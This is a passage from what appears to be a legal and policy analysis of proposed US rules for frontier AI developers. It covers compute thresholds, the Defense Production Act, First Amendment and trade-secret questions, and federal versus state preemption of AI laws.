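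Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest companies while helping smaller competitors, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Whether that works depends on the threshold. In October, Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill classed any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier, which would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

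A rough calculation suggests he has a point. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that now, and more could as chips improve. Reaching the July FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same prices, so that threshold excludes most start-ups.

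Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison only partly helps, because opening a restaurant doesn't require a costly team of specialists. But reporting and access are much lighter burdens than the certification and annual audits that worry small companies. A business that adapts an existing model to answer customers' questions would have no dangerous capability to report. A small developer with a dangerous model would have to report it, but free screening by CAISI could save it much of the expense.

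### What the Defense Production Act can support

President Biden based his reporting requirement on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports, inspect records and property, and take testimony where "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department has long used Section 705 to survey companies in defence industries. A single survey of AI developers, like the one it piloted in 2024, therefore seems fairly safe from legal challenge.

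A standing duty to report has weaker legal support. Section 705 requires officials first to define the scope and purpose of their "investigation, inspection, or inquiry", which suits a survey better than a quarterly report with no end date. The act mainly concerns whether the country can produce what its defence needs, and a developer could argue that biology test results have little to do with production. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to settle such questions themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the government also needs clear authority from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, though a request for information is probably too modest to count. No court ruled on the reporting duty Biden imposed before Trump revoked it.

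The act is also impractical as a permanent basis. Congress has to keep renewing most of it, a new president can drop the reporting duty in a day, and the maximum fine for wilfully refusing to report is $10,000, though a court can also impose up to a year in prison. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues more generally against governing new technologies through laws written for other purposes. Congress clearly has the power to regulate companies that sell AI models nationwide, so a new statute would remove most of these doubts.

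A statute that gave officials access would still need to let developers challenge a demand for access before they face a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. This safeguard would also partly meet Cruz's wish for independent judges.

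### Confidential reports and public statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts have been most suspicious of laws that make a company publish its opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The state would have published the reports.

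Confidential factual reports are much safer from free-speech challenges. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that it had a free-speech right not to disclose its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stressed that the commission was the only audience. Frederick Schauer's *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004) notes that securities and antitrust law regulate a great deal of speech without courts treating it as a constitutional matter. A seven-day notice that a model completed a simulated attack has much in common with these routine business filings.

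Keeping reports confidential does not by itself make a reporting requirement lawful. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the state on request, even though the state would have kept them confidential. The judges objected to making companies give opinions about lawful speech, but suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. An AI law should therefore require developers to report test results, model versions and incidents, but not to judge whether a model's political answers are harmful.

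A compulsory wait before publishing model weights is harder to defend, because a developer could call it a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld a ban on posting DVD-copying software because it targeted what the code did rather than any idea it expressed. Weights are even less like ordinary speech, because people can't read billions of numbers as an argument. A short, fixed wait based on a model's hacking ability would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but no court has settled how these cases apply to weights.

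### Trade secrets

Test results and training methods can be trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. A company could claim compensation if the government disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing the law allowed disclosure. Congress should therefore state in advance who may see a report and why.

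Developers already have some protection. A federal official who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), agencies can also refuse public-records requests for business information that a company keeps private and submits under a promise of confidentiality. Representative Moran's bill would add an explicit exemption. However, these rules do little to stop hackers from stealing the information.

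Warner's demand for complete model weights is more open to legal challenge. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of letting him sell the rest. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a model that can attack hospitals seems closer to a pesticide. Even so, testing on the developer's own servers would avoid most of the dispute, because the government would never hold a copy.

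Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. Christopher Morten's *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) argues that agencies can share companies' secrets with selected outsiders under binding limits on how they use them. An agency could use this approach to tell a water utility which equipment is at risk without revealing how the developer trained its model.

### One federal rule or many

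Sacks and Cruz both want a single national rulebook, but efforts to displace state AI laws have had trouble in Congress. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz at a 2025 hearing that complying with 50 sets of rules would be very difficult, and supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said the patchwork of state laws was hurting American companies in competition with China (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a tax bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who opposed the ban, celebrated the vote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. Two months later, Cruz proposed a "light-touch" federal framework that could still override state rules (Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025)).

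Unless Congress passes a law, companies can't expect the courts to strike down the state laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers treat pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

The case for a single rule is strongest for reports. A company with an escaped model should spend its time fixing the problem, and filing separate forms with the federal government, California, New York and Illinois would take up that time and add little new information. Federal agencies can also handle classified details that most state officials are not cleared to see. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

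A reporting window doesn't require overriding the states' other AI laws, which would be a much larger step. State rules on published safety plans or whistleblower protection can operate alongside a federal report, and they would still apply if the federal agency stopped enforcing its own rule. The most sensible bargain would let one federal report satisfy every state's reporting requirement, require the federal agency to share a suitable version with the states, and restore the state deadlines if the federal duty lapsed.
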